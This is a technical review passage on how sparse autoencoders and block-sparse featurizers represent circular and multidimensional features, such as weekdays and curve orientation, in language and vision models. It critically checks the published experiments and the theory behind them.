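The search is also biased towards features whose latents tile a plane closely. Evenly spaced latents in a plane stay linked at a cosine threshold of 0.5 only if neighbours are at most 60 degrees apart, which takes at least six latents. Four latents along u, v and their negatives would represent the same plane, but the method would separate them. Engels and colleagues could not explain why the search found so few interpretable features, and this may be one reason.

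### Interventions on calendar arithmetic

To test whether models use the circles, the researchers had them complete prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", with 49 prompts for weekdays and 144 for months. Mistral 7B completed 31 weekday prompts and 125 month prompts correctly, and Llama 3 8B completed 29 and 143. GPT-2 completed only 8 and 10, about as many as guessing would give, although it has both circles.

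The main intervention acts on the activation at the word that names the day:

1. Take the five leading principal components of these activations across all the prompts.
2. Fit a linear map from the five components to the day's position on a unit circle. The map determines a plane in activation space.
3. Move the activation's position in that plane to another day's, and set everything outside the plane to its average over all prompts.

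The model's answer should then change as if the prompt had named the other day. The researchers measured the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the new one, so a more negative difference means a stronger effect. A logit is the score from which the model computes a word's probability. Across 294 weekday and 1,584 month interventions, changing the plane in early layers had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation. Changing the plane usually worked better than replacing all five components and leaving the rest unchanged.

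They repeated the weekday test in Mistral with the autoencoder plane found by clustering. At layer 8, the average difference was −2.01 with this plane and −2.58 with the fitted plane. When they applied both layer-8 planes at layer 6, the fitted plane had no useful effect (0.03), while the autoencoder plane still gave −2.32.

A further test on Mistral moved the activation to each point on a grid in the plane, with 100 angles and radii from 0 to 2. The predicted day depended mainly on the angle, which suggests that the model uses the angle to determine the day.

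The test of intermediate times used phrases such as "very late on Monday". In layer 30 of Mistral, very early times lay closer to the previous day on the circle, and very late times lay closer to the next. In the clustering results for Mistral, "weekend" also lay between Saturday and Sunday. Some points therefore fall between the days, although the days are concentrated near seven points.

| Claim | Evidence | Models |
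|---|---|---|
| The feature doesn't split into single directions | Mixture and separability indices | GPT-2 |
| Its values are in circular order | Plots of the autoencoder groups | GPT-2, Mistral 7B |
| Changing a plane is enough to change the answer | Interventions with everything else averaged | Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B |
| The angle in the plane encodes the day | Grid of artificial positions | Mistral 7B |

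### Projections, prompts and word statistics

Engels and colleagues chose the principal components that showed the circles most clearly, so chance might have produced some of the order. Seven points around a centre have 360 possible cyclic orders, ignoring direction. If the arrangement were random, the probability that at least one of the six planes formed by pairs of four components would show the days in order is at most 1.7%. Twelve months have almost 20 million possible orders, so choosing among projections can't explain the month circle.

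A more serious problem is that principal component analysis can produce a circle from a feature that does not lie in a plane. Suppose the days of the week are equally frequent and the inner product between two days depends only on how many days apart they are. The principal components are then the waves cos(2πmj/7) and sin(2πmj/7) for m = 1, 2 and 3, and the pair with m = 1 forms a perfect circle. If neighbouring days have an inner product of 0.05 and all other pairs are perpendicular, this circle appears in the first two components but accounts for only 36% of the variance between the days, which is spread over six dimensions.

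The statistics of text could produce such a pattern, because neighbouring days tend to occur in similar contexts. Karkada and co-authors (2026) trace the geometry of model representations to symmetries in language statistics. Bhalla and colleagues cite this work as an explanation of where curved features come from, not as a reason to doubt them.

The interventions are the best answer to this objection. They set the other four dimensions of any such six-dimensional pattern to their average values, and in early layers they still had almost their full effect. The plane is therefore sufficient for calendar arithmetic, whatever statistics produced it, though the other dimensions may still matter for other tasks.

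The fitted plane depends on the prompts, so the prompts may have created the circle. The fit alone is weak evidence of a circle. If the seven average activations were in random positions, a linear map from five components would still account for about 5/7 of the squared length of the target coordinates. However, the autoencoder was trained on general text, and the weekday prompts also form a circle in the plane it provided. This plane also works at neighbouring layers, which makes it less likely that the prompts created the circle.

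### Capture, shattering and dilution

A researcher who knows that a plane exists may still not know how an autoencoder represents it. Bhalla and colleagues say that an autoencoder captures a manifold that lies in a b-dimensional subspace if one fixed group of at most b latents, with the coefficients that the encoder produces, reconstructs every point of the manifold to within a chosen error.

They distinguish two kinds of failure. In shattering, different latents cover different parts of the manifold and are rarely active together. In dilution, the sets of active latents overlap from one part of the manifold to the next, but no group of b latents is enough to cover all of it.

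The definition of capture is too strict for a circle centred on the origin, because an autoencoder with nonnegative coefficients needs at least three latents to cover the two-dimensional plane. Cones like those found in GPT-2 don't have this problem, because they span three dimensions and three latents can enclose them.

Bhalla and colleagues expect an autoencoder to capture the active manifolds when its sparsity budget matches their dimensions. Once a manifold has more latents than dimensions, the autoencoder no longer has to reuse the same group of latents, and a sparsity penalty may favour tiling. They tested this on 48 synthetic manifolds, including circles, spheres and helices, placed in random subspaces of R^128 with four active at a time. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 latents and budgets of 3 to 25.

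For each manifold, they greedily chose about b latents whose directions explained most of its variance, and measured how much of the manifold those latents reconstructed. This score peaked at a budget of about four, with shattering at smaller budgets and dilution at larger ones. The peak is surprising because the manifolds span 2.6 dimensions on average, so representing four of them exactly takes about ten coefficients, more than a budget of four allows.

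They then studied layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B with five types of autoencoder:

- the standard type, with an l1 penalty;
- TopK;
- BatchTopK, which applies the limit on active latents to a whole batch;
- JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each latent;
- Matryoshka, which trains nested dictionaries.

The score kept rising as the researchers allowed more latents, and levelled off when the number of latents was well above the manifold's dimension. They conclude that current autoencoders dilute manifolds. Their main curve averages over manifolds and autoencoder types, so it doesn't show which type comes closest to capturing a manifold.

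Plots of single latents show that, on the weekday circle, individual latents responded to individual days. TopK autoencoders divided the surrounding space into angular sectors, while l1 autoencoders divided it along straight boundaries. In the plots for calendar years, some latents responded to the last digit, repeating every ten years, and others responded to the decade. If the digit and the decade contribute separately and are independent, the years form a reducible feature under the definition of Engels and colleagues, and it would be correct to represent the digit and the decade with different latents.

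### Regrouping latents by their couplings

When an autoencoder divides a feature among many latents, a researcher has to find out which latents belong together. Counting how often two latents are active together is misleading, because some latents are active on almost every input, and two separate features may simply occur in the same texts. Bhalla and colleagues therefore fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets. Let s_i be 1 if latent i is active and −1 if not. The model gives each pattern of activity a probability proportional to

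exp(Σ J_ij s_i s_j + Σ h_i s_i),

where the first sum runs over pairs. The number h_i accounts for how often latent i is active. The coupling J_ij is zero exactly when latents i and j are independent given all the others. A positive coupling means that they tend to be active together, and a negative one that they tend to exclude each other.

After fitting the couplings, they look for groups of latents with strong couplings of either sign and keep those whose codes have low-dimensional structure. The average sign of the couplings within a group should be close to 1 for capture, close to −1 for shattering, and in between for dilution.

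Seven latents that each respond to a different weekday are never active together, so the average sign of their pairwise couplings is −1. Four latents along u, −u, v and −v are harder to classify. The two pairs of opposite latents have negative couplings because opposite latents are never active together. The other four pairs have positive couplings because all four latents are inactive when no day is mentioned. The average sign is therefore 1/3, even though the four latents form a compact code for a plane, using nonnegative coefficients.

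To compare Ising couplings with four other measures of similarity, the researchers took the three most important latents for each of the colour, day and temperature features. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation separated the features best. The cosine between decoder directions, which Engels and colleagues had used, failed to separate them. The test used only nine latents, and it doesn't contradict the earlier discoveries, since cosines still link the neighbours in a fine tiling.

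When Bhalla and colleagues applied the method without labels to a BatchTopK autoencoder, it recovered groups of latents for temperature, colours and political bias, and found a new group for uncertainty and measurement error in scientific texts. They do not name the weekday circle among the recovered groups. They call such regrouping unreliable, because latents that respond to several things blur the couplings, and regard it as a workaround until autoencoders learn manifolds directly.

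Hours that occur only with weekdays are also a problem here. The Ising model removes indirect dependence through other latents, but the direct dependence that remains could come from a shared block or from two separate features that appear in the same texts.

### The same autoencoder from different seeds

If a feature occupies a block, separate training runs might learn the same subspace but different directions within it. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on activations from layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and k = 64. The autoencoders were trained on the same activations in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights.

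A latent counts as reappearing in another run if that run has a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the latent's own. A latent is stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. About 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable.

Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Automatic descriptions of unstable latents often referred to fragments of words, and 39% of them included the word "substring", compared with 11% for stable latents. Removing unstable latents damaged reconstruction and next-word prediction much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to compensate for their rarity.

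Gerasimov and colleagues compared the spaces that stable and unstable latents span. The effective rank of a set of vectors estimates how many dimensions it uses, counting weakly used dimensions only in part. It was 59% to 65% of the 768 dimensions for unstable latents and about 80% for stable ones. The leading directions of the unstable set in one run also described the unstable sets of other runs well. They infer that much of the instability comes from different choices of basis within a shared subspace.

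To show that this can happen, they built a synthetic dictionary of 100 features in R^32, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while those in the plane reappeared with a probability of about 0.25.

### Testing the basis explanation

The subspaces in GPT-2 have an effective rank of 0.59 to 0.65, or about 450 to 500 dimensions, which makes them far larger than a block such as the weekday plane. The result could reflect many small blocks, but it does not identify any.

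The rule for matching latents also limits what ambiguity inside a block can explain. Suppose each run learns an orthonormal basis of the same block in a random orientation. A latent counts as reappearing if another run has a basis vector within 45.6 degrees of it, the angle whose cosine is 0.7.

| Block dimension b | Chance that a latent reappears |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 45% |
| 4 | 38% |
| 6 | 24% |
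| 8 | 14% |
| 12 | 5% |

Under this assumption, the chance falls below 5% only in blocks of at least 12 dimensions. If a run instead covers a plane with four or more evenly spaced latents, every direction in the plane has a match. Rotations inside planes therefore cannot explain the latents that Gerasimov and colleagues call unstable. Even the features in their synthetic plane, at about 0.25, would not fall below the 5% threshold. Ambiguity in larger blocks remains possible.

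Part of the difference in effective rank could also come from set size, since there are about 1,600 unstable latents and 8,600 stable ones. For random directions, the size difference alone would lower the effective rank by about 6% if it is computed from singular values, and by about 18% if it is computed from their squares. The observed reduction is 20 to 27%, so the comparison needs sets of equal size.

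Reproducible subspaces do not require blocks either. If each run drew its unstable latents independently from the same uneven distribution of directions, the sets would have similar leading directions even though no individual latent reappeared. Unstable latents seem more likely to lie in low-variance directions, because they contribute little to reconstruction, but such a distribution could also arise if all runs placed latents where activations vary most. When Gerasimov and colleagues gave low-variance directions more weight in training, instability fell, although reconstruction became much worse.

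Rarity is another possible cause, since the autoencoder has fewer examples of a rare feature to learn from. The training method also matters. On the same layer, an autoencoder with an l1 penalty had only 0.3% unstable latents, while the unstable share for TopK rose from 5% to 12% as the budget grew from 32 to 80. The rise fits the basis explanation, because a larger budget allows more equivalent ways to represent a subspace. The evidence is not decisive, because the l1 autoencoder also reconstructed less accurately and may have left out some rare features.

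In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) checked whether features fail to match because of too little data. They compared autoencoders trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. They paired latents one to one, separately by encoder and decoder directions. A latent counted as recovered if both pairings agreed and both cosines exceeded 0.7.

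| Training tokens | BatchTopK latents recovered | ReLU latents recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

These results are for Gemma 2 2B. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at the smaller budgets, so the autoencoder could reconstruct accurately without learning the same features. The steady rise shows that many mismatches at 5 million tokens came from too little data rather than from an ambiguity that would remain with more data.

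Gerasimov and colleagues used a billion tokens in their main experiment, so their results should suffer less from this problem. When they varied the amount of training up to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%. This remainder is more likely than the rest to reflect real ambiguity. Ghosh and colleagues cannot estimate it, because they compare amounts of data rather than random seeds. They prove that the features learned from a random fraction of the data converge to those learned from all of it, but the proof assumes that the best dictionary is unique up to the order of its latents, which is false if a block can rotate without changing the loss.

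A more direct test would group the latents within each run, for example by their couplings, and measure the principal angles between the subspaces spanned by matching groups from different runs. Under basis ambiguity, these angles should be small even where the individual latents differ. A feature that varies continuously, such as hue, would be a better test case than the weekdays, because the weekdays' isolated values can fix the orientation of a tiling.

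## Autoencoders that learn blocks instead of directions

A researcher can train an autoencoder whose units are blocks instead of regrouping single latents after training. Two groups published such autoencoders in June 2026. Fel and colleagues trained theirs, which they call block-sparse featurizers, mainly on image models. Dalili and Mahdavi trained theirs on language models, in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*.

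### Selecting blocks by length

A block-sparse featurizer reconstructs an activation as a sum of contributions D_g z_g. Its encoder computes b coordinates for every block, and only blocks with long coordinate vectors stay active. The coordinates may be negative, because a ReLU would confine each block's contributions to a cone inside its subspace. Fel and colleagues propose three variants:

| Variant | Encoder | Selection |
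|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | A separate linear map | Keep the k longest blocks |
| Grassmannian | The transposed decoder, times one learned number | Keep the k longest blocks |
| Group lasso | A separate linear map | Shorten every block by a learned threshold and drop those that reach zero |

The group-lasso variant also adds the sum of the blocks' lengths to the training loss.

In the Grassmannian variant, the atoms of each block are orthonormal, so the length of z_g equals the length of the block's contribution. In the other two variants, the atoms may be non-orthogonal or differ in length, so a change of basis inside a block can make the block more likely to be selected. Of these changes, only rotations are guaranteed to leave the selection unchanged.

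### Where the penalty comes from

Fel and colleagues derive a penalty on active blocks from a spike-and-slab prior. Each block is independently inactive with probability 1 − π (the spike). Otherwise its coordinates are uniform in a ball of radius R (the slab). The activation is the sum of the contributions plus Gaussian noise of variance σ² in each coordinate. In the negative logarithm of the posterior probability, the noise gives the squared error divided by 2σ², and the prior adds the same constant for every active block. Multiplying by σ² shows that the most probable code minimises

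½ ‖x − Dz‖² + λ × (number of active blocks), with λ = σ² ln( vol(B_R) (1 − π)/π ),

where vol(B_R) is the volume of the ball. Other slabs give other penalties, including the group-lasso penalty. Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard, and the three variants are different ways of approximating it.

This λ depends on the unit of length, because the calculation compares a probability at zero with a probability density elsewhere. Integrating over the coordinates of an active block instead removes this dependence, because it divides the volume by (2πσ²)^(b/2). Larger blocks then need longer contributions to be worth activating. If each block is active in one of 200 inputs and R = 10σ, the threshold is about 4.3σ for a single plane and about 6.0σ for an eight-dimensional block.

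### Recovering known manifolds

To test the featurizers, Fel and colleagues placed lines, circles, spheres, tori and other shapes in random subspaces and summed contributions from a few shapes at a time. They matched each shape to the block whose activity best predicted its presence, then measured R², the fraction of variance in the shape's contribution that the block reconstructed. The three variants scored between 0.93 and 0.97, compared with 0.99 for an oracle and about 0.53 for a TopK autoencoder.

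Fel, Kowal and Byun, in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, compare one block of dimension b with the autoencoder's best b directions. If coefficients must be nonnegative, b directions may be too few. For example, four latents along u, −u, v and −v represent a circle perfectly, but any two of them capture only half its variance. A score near 0.5 therefore does not show that the autoencoder tiled the shapes.

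In the same test, a mixture of factor analysers, which assigns each activation to a single subspace, scored 0.38. When Fel and colleagues added its subspaces' contributions instead of averaging them, the score rose to 0.88.

### Choosing the block size by description length

Reconstruction always improves with larger blocks, so it can't determine the block size b. Fel and colleagues instead count the bits needed to describe an activation of DINOv3, an image model, to a fixed accuracy. The total includes the bits that specify which blocks are active, their coordinates, and the remaining error, plus a share of the bits needed to describe the dictionary. They chose the accuracy by degrading the activations until the model's performance suffered. An R² of 0.8 was enough for classification and segmentation, while depth estimation required about 0.9.

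Identifying active atoms by block can take far fewer bits than identifying them separately. With 4,096 blocks of six atoms, naming 20 active blocks takes 179 bits, while naming any 120 of the 24,576 atoms takes 1,089. This saving does not explain the published curves, because each curve keeps G and k fixed while b varies, so naming the active blocks takes the same number of bits at every b. Larger blocks do better on these curves only if the reduction in error saves more bits than the extra coordinates and atoms add.

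The Grassmannian variant gave the shortest descriptions with blocks of two to four dimensions. The vanilla variant did best with one to three, so single directions were sometimes best. Description length changed little near the best sizes, and the grid of sizes was coarse, so Fel and colleagues trust only the general preference for moderately sized blocks.

Fel and colleagues also measured how many dimensions the blocks used, using the stable rank, which is the total variance of a block's coordinates divided by the variance along its strongest direction. The average stable rank levelled off near three, even when blocks had 16 dimensions, and they conclude that most visual concepts in DINOv3 have two to four dimensions.

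In the same experiment, the effective rank, which gives more weight to weak directions, was higher, at about ten dimensions (60 to 66% of those available) for the vanilla and Grassmannian variants at b = 16. The estimate of two to four dimensions therefore describes how concentrated the variance is, and a concept may still need more dimensions for accurate reconstruction.

### The curve manifold in InceptionV1

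Earlier researchers had found neurons and autoencoder latents in InceptionV1 that each respond to curves of a particular orientation. Fel and colleagues found one 16-dimensional block that responds to curves of every orientation. As they rotated an artificial curve through 360 degrees, the block's contribution traced a closed loop, which they split into waves that repeat once, twice, three times and so on per turn. The first three waves carried 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance.

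Orientation is a one-dimensional circular variable, but its contributions span at least six dimensions because each wave occupies its own plane. A two-dimensional block could capture at most 59% of this block's variation. If each wave has equal variance along both axes of its plane, the stable rank is at most about 3.4, which is below six because stable rank gives less weight to dimensions with less variance.

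To check that the higher waves were not noise, Fel and colleagues gave the block an artificial input containing only the first wave and matched noise. Each higher wave then carried about 0.04% of the variance. The higher waves therefore come from the network, but they need not be separate features. A population of neurons that each respond to a narrow range of orientations produces several waves, just as similarities between neighbouring days can produce more than one wave in the weekday example.

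### The nuclear-norm penalty

Fel and colleagues suspect that block sparsity is not the right model for language. Dalili and Mahdavi's subspace-aware autoencoder tests it there. The design resembles the vanilla variant: a linear encoder computes p_g = E_g x for each block, and the k blocks with the longest p_g stay active. The training loss also includes

λ × the sum over g of ‖D_g E_g‖_*,

where the nuclear norm ‖·‖_* is the sum of a matrix's singular values. This penalty favours blocks that use few dimensions.

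Dalili and Mahdavi prove that, in a simple case, minimising the loss gives one block per feature. The data contain a single feature whose contributions are uniform on the sphere of radius t in a d-dimensional subspace V, with d ≥ 2. Each block has at least d dimensions, at most one block may be active per input, and 0 < λ < t²/d. Under these conditions, every global minimum uses the same block for almost every input, and the range of that block's reconstruction map is exactly V.

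To see why, consider one direction in V, and let m be the average over all inputs of the squared component along it, counting only inputs sent to a particular block. If the block multiplies this component by s, the error and penalty are

(1 − s)² m + λs.

When m > λ/2, the best s gives a loss of λ − λ²/(4m). Otherwise it is best to ignore the direction, which gives a loss of m. The minimum loss is a concave function of m and is zero at m = 0, so dividing m between two blocks cannot lower the total. A standard trace inequality extends this argument to all directions at once.

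For a unit circle with λ = 0.1, using one block gives a loss of 0.19. If one block instead encodes the inputs nearest to u and −u, and another encodes the rest, the total loss is at least 0.33. Without the nuclear norm, both arrangements reconstruct the circle perfectly and have zero loss.

The argument uses only second moments, so it also supports representing seven isolated weekdays with one block, whereas the earlier uniqueness results often allowed them to be split into seven lines. However, the loss fails to keep two features apart if they never occur together and a block is large enough to hold both, because merging them never raises the loss.

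In a trained GPT-2 autoencoder, one six-dimensional block responded to days, months, years and seasons. The four categories occupied different regions of the block, so they remained distinguishable, but the block did not isolate the weekday feature.

Dalili and Mahdavi also argue that estimating a subspace can take fewer activations than learning a tiling, but their bounds do not establish this for planes. For a plane in R^768 with 10% error and 95% confidence, about 529,000 activations are enough to estimate the subspace by their bound, while seeing each of 16 tiling atoms at least once requires at least 86. We can't tell from these numbers which method needs fewer activations, because 529,000 is an upper bound on what the first needs and 86 is a lower bound on what the second needs.

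### Results on GPT-2

For layer 7 of GPT-2, Dalili and Mahdavi trained an autoencoder with 4,096 blocks of dimension 6, of which 20 are active. They compared it with TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders with the same number of atoms and a target of 120 active latents. The table shows the best result among those three for each measure.

| Measure | Blocks | Best single-direction autoencoder |
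|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction score | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Full first-letter absorption (lower is better) | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Mean family absorption (lower is better) | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Member prediction | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Automated interpretability | 83.2% | 88.4% |

The reconstruction score measures how well GPT-2 predicts the next word when reconstructions replace its activations. It is 100% for the original activations and 0% when zeros replace them. The block autoencoder loses 1.3 points, about four times as much as the best alternative. Automated interpretability measures how well a language model can predict a unit's activity from a written description of the unit. This prediction may be harder if a block contains several related values.

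Absorption occurs when the latents that usually represent a feature stay inactive and other latents represent it instead. Blocks had a consistent advantage for families such as weekdays and colours, but not for first letters. With half as many active coefficients, BatchTopK had lower first-letter absorption than the block autoencoder. The training setups also differed, because only the block autoencoder used normalised inputs and learning-rate warmup.

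Member prediction tests whether units that detect a family also identify the member, such as which weekday a text mentions. A classifier could use the coordinates of one block or of up to six single latents, but each unit had to be active on at least half of the family's examples. Seven latents that each detect one weekday would identify the day perfectly, but if the days were equally frequent, each latent would be active on only a seventh of the examples and would not qualify. The test therefore excludes the finest tilings, and the 86.2% does not show that single latents contain less information about the day. Allowing up to 24 atoms reduced the gap, with 94.8% for blocks and 86.7% for BatchTopK.

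### Steering Mistral 7B

Dalili and Mahdavi's autoencoder for Mistral 7B had 4,096 blocks of dimension 8, with ten active. Its rate of full first-letter absorption was 4.4%, compared with 17.0% for a published autoencoder, but the two differed in size, sparsity and amount of training.

They then tested whether the blocks affect the model's predictions. In prompts such as "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on", they removed the part of Monday's activation that lay in the weekday block's subspace. The total probability of weekday names as the next word fell from 90.0% to 45.2%, and the equivalent probability for months fell from 86.1% to 40.9%. When they instead removed control subspaces, or subtracted a random vector as long as the removed part, the probability was still at least 88.1% for weekdays and 84.7% for months.

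In a second test, they replaced the name with an unrelated noun and added the block's average contribution for month or weekday names. At twice the usual strength, this raised the probability of month names from 5.6% to 78.7% and of weekday names from 5.0% to 80.1%. Control vectors of the same length gave at most 7.2% and 11.3%.

These controls are good evidence that the blocks influence whether the model names a month or a weekday, but they do not test the circles inside the blocks. Adding an average contribution uses a single direction, and the total probability does not distinguish Monday from Tuesday. A test of the circle would move the contribution from one day to another inside the block, as Engels and colleagues did in their planes.

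### Do learned blocks recur?

In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (August 2026) tested the Grassmannian variant on a larger synthetic problem. They placed 128 features in R^128, half straight segments and half curved shapes such as circles, helices and swiss rolls. Each of the 300,000 samples combined four features. The featurizer had 256 blocks of dimension 3, with four active, a configuration that should have suited the problem well.

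They compared it with an autoencoder of the same size, with and without two methods for grouping its latents after training. The table gives the average R² when features occurred independently and when some tended to occur together.

| Method | Independent | Correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Single latents | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Latents grouped by ValuePCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Latents grouped by partial correlations | 0.65 | 0.59 |
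| Block-sparse featurizer | 0.77 | 0.77 |

This confirms the advantage of blocks and shows that correlated features do not remove it. But 0.77 is well below the 0.93 to 0.97 that Fel and colleagues reported. The encoder explains part of the shortfall. Suppose it projects each activation onto the correct block. If the subspaces are random and all active features contribute vectors of equal length, the three other active features add an average error of 3 × 3/128, or 7% of one contribution's squared length. Even a perfect dictionary would then score only about 0.93.

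Jerpelea and Ananthram trained the featurizer ten times from different random seeds. Segments, spheres, helices and tori almost always occupied one well-matched block. The featurizer recovered other shapes in some runs and split them in others, usually between two blocks. Between two runs, the activity of most blocks matched one to one, and the exceptions were blocks whose features tended to split.

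Every feature occupied a single block in at least one run, so splitting is not inherent to any of them. Changing the number of blocks to 128 or 512 did not prevent splitting, and allowing eight active blocks caused every feature to split. The runs suggest that blocks can recur across seeds, but they also show that training can settle on different dictionaries. They do not show whether blocks recur in a language model.

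The two blocks that shared a feature usually covered nearly perpendicular parts of its subspace. They began to specialise on the feature at about the same time, briefly became more similar, and then diverged. Jerpelea and Ananthram suggest that each block learns most from the samples on which it is active, which reinforces small differences between the blocks, but they say they do not fully understand the process.

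Their remedy, Tournament Top-K, goes through the blocks from longest to shortest. It skips a block that overlaps too much with one it has already accepted, and records a win for the accepted block. If their overlap later becomes large, the block with more wins excludes the other whenever they compete from then on. On correlated data, this raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 0.77 to 0.90. Random synthetic subspaces rarely overlap much, but related features in a language model might, and the rule could then suppress a real feature.

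Some blocks also merged concepts, holding up to three separate segments because every block had three dimensions. A block's rank is therefore not always the dimension of one concept, which also weakens the estimate for DINOv3. Jerpelea and Ananthram tried to avoid merging by mixing blocks of one, two and three dimensions, but all four selection rules failed. Training did not reach a correct assignment of features to blocks, even though one would have had a lower loss.

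In brief experiments on DINOv3 and CLIP, another image model, they found that removing blocks affected the corresponding features. Most features were split across several blocks, which had to be removed together. They also trained one set of block coordinates to reconstruct activations from both networks. On synthetic data, some of a block's coordinates could then hold a feature of one network while the rest held an unrelated feature of the other. Reserving some blocks for each network made this much rarer.

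### Checking a trained configuration against the theory

The GPT-2 configuration, which has G = 4,096, b = 6, k = 20 and n = 768, can be compared directly with the uniqueness conditions for a known dictionary. Dalili and Mahdavi do not report the figures below, which are calculated from these values.

Uniqueness requires at least 2kb = 240 dimensions, and 768 are available. If the subspaces were chosen at random, representations would be unique with up to 64 active blocks. But a trained dictionary is not random, and checking its uniqueness directly would mean testing about 3 × 10^96 sets of 40 blocks.

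The coherence test cannot provide the guarantee instead. If every block uses all six dimensions, the packing limit gives

μ_S ≥ √((4,096 × 6/768 − 1)/4,095) ≈ 0.087.

The test (2k − 1) μ_S < 1 then covers at most six active blocks. Covering 20 would require μ_S below 1/39, or about 0.026. Even if every block used only one dimension, the packing limit would keep μ_S at or above 0.033, so no dictionary in this space can pass the test for 20 active blocks if 4,096 of its blocks can become active. Dalili and Mahdavi assume this coherence condition for recovering blocks in their model of activations, but their trained configuration cannot satisfy it.

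They measured the actual overlap in a smaller GPT-2 autoencoder, using the main directions of its 500 most active blocks. The median cosine between the closest directions of two blocks was 0.131, and 0.16% of pairs, about 200, exceeded 0.5. A single such pair limits the coherence guarantee to representations with one active block, although those with more may still be unique.

Uniqueness would also not ensure that the encoder finds the right blocks, because it chooses all k at once, without the refitting of block orthogonal matching pursuit. Suppose the blocks are orthonormal and the encoder projects onto each of them. The weakest active block has a projection of length at least ℓ_min − (k − 1) μ_S ℓ_max, where ℓ_min and ℓ_max are the shortest and longest contributions. An inactive block can reach k μ_S ℓ_max. Correct selection is therefore guaranteed if

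(2k − 1) μ_S < ℓ_min/ℓ_max.

With six active blocks and μ_S = 0.087, the weakest contribution would have to be at least 96% as long as the strongest, a requirement the greedy method does not have.

Interference also causes errors in the estimated contributions of correctly selected blocks. Suppose 20 blocks are active, their subspaces are random six-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space, and their contributions are equally long. Projecting onto one block then picks up an average squared error from the others of 19 × 6/768 ≈ 0.15 times the contribution's squared length, which is a root-mean-square error of about 39% of its length. A separately trained encoder may reduce this error, especially if blocks that often occur together are closer to perpendicular than random ones.

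No theorem here shows that a learned encoder recovers several active blocks from one input. Dalili and Mahdavi's guarantee covers one feature and one active block, and they leave sums of features out of scope. To measure how much the encoder loses, one could keep the trained dictionary and recode the same activations with block orthogonal matching pursuit. If the two methods often choose different blocks, the active set depends on the encoder as well as the dictionary.
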